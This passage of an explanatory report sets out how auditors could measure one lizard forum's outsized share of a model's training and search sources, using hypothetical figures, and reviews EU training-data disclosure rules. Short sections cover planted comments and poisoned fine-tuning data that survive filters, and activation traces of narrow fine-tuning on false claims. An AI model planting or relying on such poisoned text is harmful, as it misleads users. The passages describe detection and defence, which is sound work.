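Some developers already sort their corpora by subject. Graf and colleagues describe how the Dolma 3 pipeline labels each page by topic so that its quality filter can apply a different threshold to each topic. Nishida and colleagues used another public classifier, with 26 categories such as "Finance" and "Food and Drink". These labels are much too broad for an audit of niche subjects, since a page about the lizard would share a category with many pages about other subjects.

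An auditor measuring one forum's share of the text about a lizard species could search for the lizard's common and scientific names, using a tool such as infini-gram. But people on a forum about a single species rarely need to name it. A thread called "She won't eat" may never name the species, so the search would miss it and underestimate the forum's share. Adding the forum's other pages corrects for this, and might raise the total from 3,900 documents to 6,000. The auditor should also read a random sample, in case some pages are about a different animal with the same common name.

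The next step is to count the sources. The effective number of sources depends on what the auditor does about copies.

| What the auditor counts | Forum | Wiki | Each small website | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 6,000 documents | 85% | 7% | 1% | 1.4 |
| The 2,400 left after removing near-copies | 70% | 15% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| The same 2,400, with reworded copies of the forum's guide counted as the forum's | 91% | – | 1.9% (five sites) | 1.2 |

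All three figures are useful. A model is more likely to learn a repeated passage, so the first figure is the best guide to what the model was trained to predict. The last is the closest to the number of independent sources, assuming that the wiki and three of the small websites took most of their text from the forum's pinned guide.

Software can find near-copies if it compares passages, but in Graf and colleagues' study, a tool that compared whole pages did not change how many planted comments survived. Reworded copies are harder to find, and someone may have to read the small websites to see where their advice came from. A moderator could help without the training corpus by searching the forum's database for its most quoted posts.

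The third step needs a threshold, such as an effective number below three. Any threshold is arbitrary, and most narrow subjects would probably fall below it. Many of them would be harmless, so the developer could rank the flagged subjects by how often people ask about them and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An outsider can't see how often people ask, so this ranking is easier for the developer.

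### Questions on which the forum and the vets disagree

Developers could test the model on questions where the forum and the experts disagree, because when the two give the same answer, a correct reply doesn't show which of them the model is following.

Suppose two reptile vets help write 120 questions with reference answers. The forum's guide matches the vets' answers on 80 and differs on 40, including how long to leave the ultraviolet lamp on. With web search off, the model gives the shared answer to 74 of the 80. On the other 40, it gives the forum's answer 27 times, the vets' answer nine times, and something else four times.

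Measured against the vets' answers, the model is right on 69% of the questions overall. It is right on 93% of those where the forum agrees with the vets and only 23% of those where they disagree. The overall figure alone would look like an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge of a rare animal.

The vets may get some of these questions wrong, since few vets will have treated this species, whereas some forum members have kept it for decades. A vet may also have learned about the species from the forum. Both vets could write down their evidence for each answer, so that the auditor could set aside questions on which neither the vets nor the forum have much evidence.

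This step may cost more than the computing. If each vet spends ten minutes on a question, the two will need 40 hours in total, which costs $4,000 at $100 an hour.

### Taking the forum out of the training text

A model that gives the forum's answers might have learned them elsewhere. The most direct test is to train one model with the forum's pages and another without them.

Graf and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models in roughly nine hours each, on four machines with Nvidia H100 chips. If each machine has eight chips and a chip rents for $3 an hour, one run costs about $860.

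A model this small needs a specially prepared corpus. Its 52 billion training tokens would be only 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, so a random sample would contain about 27 of the forum's 5,100 pages. The model would learn almost nothing about the lizard with or without them. The auditor should instead keep all the lizard documents in one version of the corpus and replace the forum's pages with unrelated text in the other. Both models would then train for equally long, unlike those in the trivia experiment by Kandpal and colleagues.

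Small models are bad at answering questions about rare facts, but the auditor can compare probabilities instead, as Graf and colleagues did with brands. For each disputed question, the auditor checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the forum's answer or the vets' answer.

Suppose the model trained with the forum prefers the forum's answer on 26 of the 40 questions, and the model trained without it on 20. Without the forum, nine answers switch to the vets' side and three to the forum's. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time, so forty questions and one pair of models are too few to detect a modest effect. Three pairs would cost about $5,200 and show how much the results vary between runs.

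If the preference hardly changes, the wiki and the copied guides may have been enough to produce it. The auditor could remove those as well and retrain the model.

The auditor could instead estimate the forum's influence without retraining. Nishida and colleagues estimate how much a passage changed the weights by using copies of the model that developers routinely save during training. On the smallest model they studied, with 70 million parameters, the estimates correlated with a more exact calculation at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training. But a passage can change the weights a lot without affecting what the model writes about ultraviolet lamps, so this method could complement the retraining test but not replace it.

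### Taking the forum out of the search results

The sixth step requires fewer resources. The auditor turns web search on, asks the 40 disputed questions, then blocks the forum and asks them again. Answers vary between attempts, so it would be sensible to ask each question five times with the forum available and five times with it blocked, for 400 answers in total.

Suppose the assistant typically gives the forum's answer to 31 questions when it can read the forum and to 14 when it can't. Then retrieval explains much of the forum's influence. The remaining 14 answers could come from websites that copied the guide or from what the model learned in training.

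The assistant must be able to search for other pages after the audit blocks the forum, which the agent in the Cornell Tech experiment could not do. Otherwise the audit couldn't separate the effect of losing the forum from the effect of having less text. Outsiders could run this test on an open agent such as Co-STORM.

Developers could also check what the assistant does when the forum is blocked and it finds no other source. If it says it can't find a reliable answer, blocking the forum has made it more honest about a subject with little evidence. If it guesses, people may be better off when it can use the forum.

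### Whether the model is less sure of itself

A model should be less confident when its information comes from one community. But its confidence may not drop, because many posts that repeat a guide can make the guide's answer very probable, and the model may be unable to detect that the posts share a source.

To test this, the auditor needs a second subject with about as many documents but many more sources. Suppose a better-known gecko has an effective number of 15. The auditor asks the model how likely each of its answers is to be right, and the average is 86% for the gecko and 84% for the lizard. The model's actual accuracy is 85% for the gecko and 69% for the lizard.

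The model is therefore overconfident by one percentage point about the gecko and by 15 about the lizard. The developer could not detect this problem from stated confidence alone, because a model that knew both animals equally well could also be equally confident about both. If the gap appeared for many pairs of subjects, the developer could train the model to express more doubt about subjects flagged in the third step.

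### Traces of narrow training

An auditor can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a single subject changes these numbers even when the model is processing unrelated text. For each of 33 fine-tuned models, the researchers ran the model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens.

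These differences contained clear information about the fine-tuning data. One model had been trained on false claims about baking. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about baking cakes. An AI agent that could see such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

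This could help an outsider who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data. If a company had fine-tuned its assistant on posts from one lizard forum, the traces might reveal it. They are much less likely to reveal a forum's role in pretraining. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, and in pretraining a niche forum is always mixed with a huge amount of other text.

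Checks on the finished model are also useful because filters can miss planted text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned fine-tuning data survived every data-level defence they tested. They recommend also checking where data came from and auditing the trained model.

### Three proposed filters

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers prepare web text, but didn't test any of them. All three are meant to stop planted comments and could have side effects on a subject with few sources.

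First, developers could treat comments separately from the rest of a page. Current filters mostly accept or reject whole pages, so a bad comment can get into a corpus because it is below a good article. A developer could remove all comments or filter them more strictly. Software could recognise many of them by their layout, since 85.2% of the pages where the researchers found comments used the WordPress publishing system. On a forum, however, visitors write nearly everything, so a program that deleted every post as a comment would remove most of what the model could learn about the lizard.

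Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. In the lizard example, that means the wiki. Halving its weight would lower the effective number of sources from 1.9 to 1.7, because the forum would make up a larger share of the text. The lizard text would be harder for a stranger to alter but more dependent on one community. Halving the forum's weight instead would raise the effective number to 2.9, but it would reduce the already small amount of lizard text the model learns from.

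The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat new comments as a higher risk. This would work best on quiet pages. If a dozen threads that had been silent since 2015 all gained a post praising the same brand of lamp, that would be worth investigating. On a busy forum, new posts appear all the time, and some of them correct old advice. A developer who discarded them would keep the old advice without its corrections. It would be safer to use the comparison to decide which posts to check.

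Anyone with access to Common Crawl can compare its old and new copies of a page if the crawler saved the page more than once. Forum moderators have better evidence, because they can see when an account was created and what else it has posted. Graf and colleagues also advise website owners to require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use tools that flag repetitive comments.

### Paying for a second source

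Filters can only remove text or change its weight. To add an independent view of the lizard, a developer has to find one that isn't yet in the corpus or pay someone to write it.

Companies already buy this kind of material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions partnerships that can include access to private archives, and data that experienced professionals created to improve the model's help with their kind of work. It also describes using AI models to generate more text where specialised data is scarce. Generated text is a second source only if it draws on something new, because a model that learned about the lizard from the forum would mostly restate the forum's advice.

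If the developer pays vets to write 200 pages about the lizard and adds them to the 2,400 documents left after removing near-copies, the effective number of sources rises from 1.9 to only 2.2. Including each new page four times raises it to 2.8, and earlier research suggests this repetition does little harm. The pages could help more than expected from these figures if they directly address the 40 disputed questions, and the developer can check this by asking the model those questions again.

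A model could also retrieve the new pages when it answers a question. The vets could publish them on a website that search engines list, which would help other companies' assistants too. That might be the better use of the money, because the vets could correct a page at any time.

### Telling users that an answer rests on one community

When there is no second source to buy, the assistant can still tell the user where its answer came from, with a sentence such as "Most of this advice comes from one keepers' forum, and I found no veterinary source for it."

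This is fairly easy when the assistant has searched the web, since a program can count the pages it used from each website. It is harder when the model answers from memory, because the model can't count the documents it was trained on. The developer would have to supply a list of flagged subjects from the third step of the audit.

A label might not change what people do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares rules on AI data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A developer could test a label by showing it to some users and not others, then comparing how many in each group open a source or ask a vet.

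### What the EU makes companies disclose

Most outsiders can't carry out the first three steps on a commercial model, because they don't have its corpus. The European Union's AI Act gives them a little information by requiring companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

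The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. Companies that crawled the web themselves must also list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can instead list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

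One purpose of the summary is to help businesses that build on a model judge how diverse its data is. A list of the largest websites doesn't show how diverse the data is within each subject. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 subjects equally, and a different forum supplies all the text on each one. The effective number of sources is 1,000 for the whole corpus but one for each subject. A reader of the list would see 1,000 forums of equal size and might conclude that the data was very diverse.

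The lizard forum would probably be on a large company's list, if the company had crawled it. If the 2 billion documents came from 14.7 million websites, about as many as in Wettig and colleagues' collection, the top 10% would be almost 1.5 million names. At most 392,000 websites could have 5,100 pages or more, since that many would use up all 2 billion documents. The forum would therefore be on the list unless its pages were unusually short. But the template doesn't include each site's subject or size, so the list wouldn't show that the forum supplied 85% of the text on an animal. The forum would almost certainly not be on a small company's list of 1,000 names.

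The list also doesn't show which communities within a large platform were used, because it gives only the main domain name. Reddit posts would appear as reddit.com whether they came from thousands of communities or only a few.

Text from Common Crawl doesn't count towards the list, because the template treats it as a public dataset. A company that got the lizard forum from Common Crawl would only have to name Common Crawl. The template also leaves out pages that an assistant looks up while answering, although the European Commission acknowledges that these can have a significant influence. A complete summary for ChatGPT's model would therefore not have revealed that ChatGPT used the Ballot Brief.

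Some of the gaps are deliberate, to protect trade secrets. Companies don't have to disclose the mix of sources, and they give the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. Open Future had asked for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets (*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*). Other gaps come from unclear wording. Soon after the template came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether companies should work out the top 10% separately for text, images and other types of content.

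### What companies have published

Few companies published summaries in the first months. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four, along with a similar Microsoft document not labelled as a summary. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether each field was complete and easy to understand. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. These scores measure how well a company filled in the form, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a few communities supplied most of the text on a subject. The template asks for few details about licensed data, so the image company Bria had little to disclose in its summary,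 which got 87% and 95%.

By August, there were many more summaries, but they were less informative on average. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports an average grade of C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. None of the companies had named the websites they crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used. This is a serious omission because an outside auditor who knew the version could download it and count the lizard pages in it, though not see which ones the company's filters had removed.

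OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement began. The field for domain names lists types of website, including "community and general-interest sites" and technical repositories, but no domain names. The summary confirms that the training data includes text from Common Crawl but doesn't specify which version.

The Commission's first requests under its new powers asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

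The owner of the lizard forum could ask a company whether it used the forum's content. The Commission recommends that companies answer such requests from copyright holders, but this is voluntary. A yes would confirm that the forum was in the training data, but not how much of the lizard text it supplied. Companies could publish that figure for each flagged subject without naming any websites, which would reveal much less about their data than a full list of sources would.
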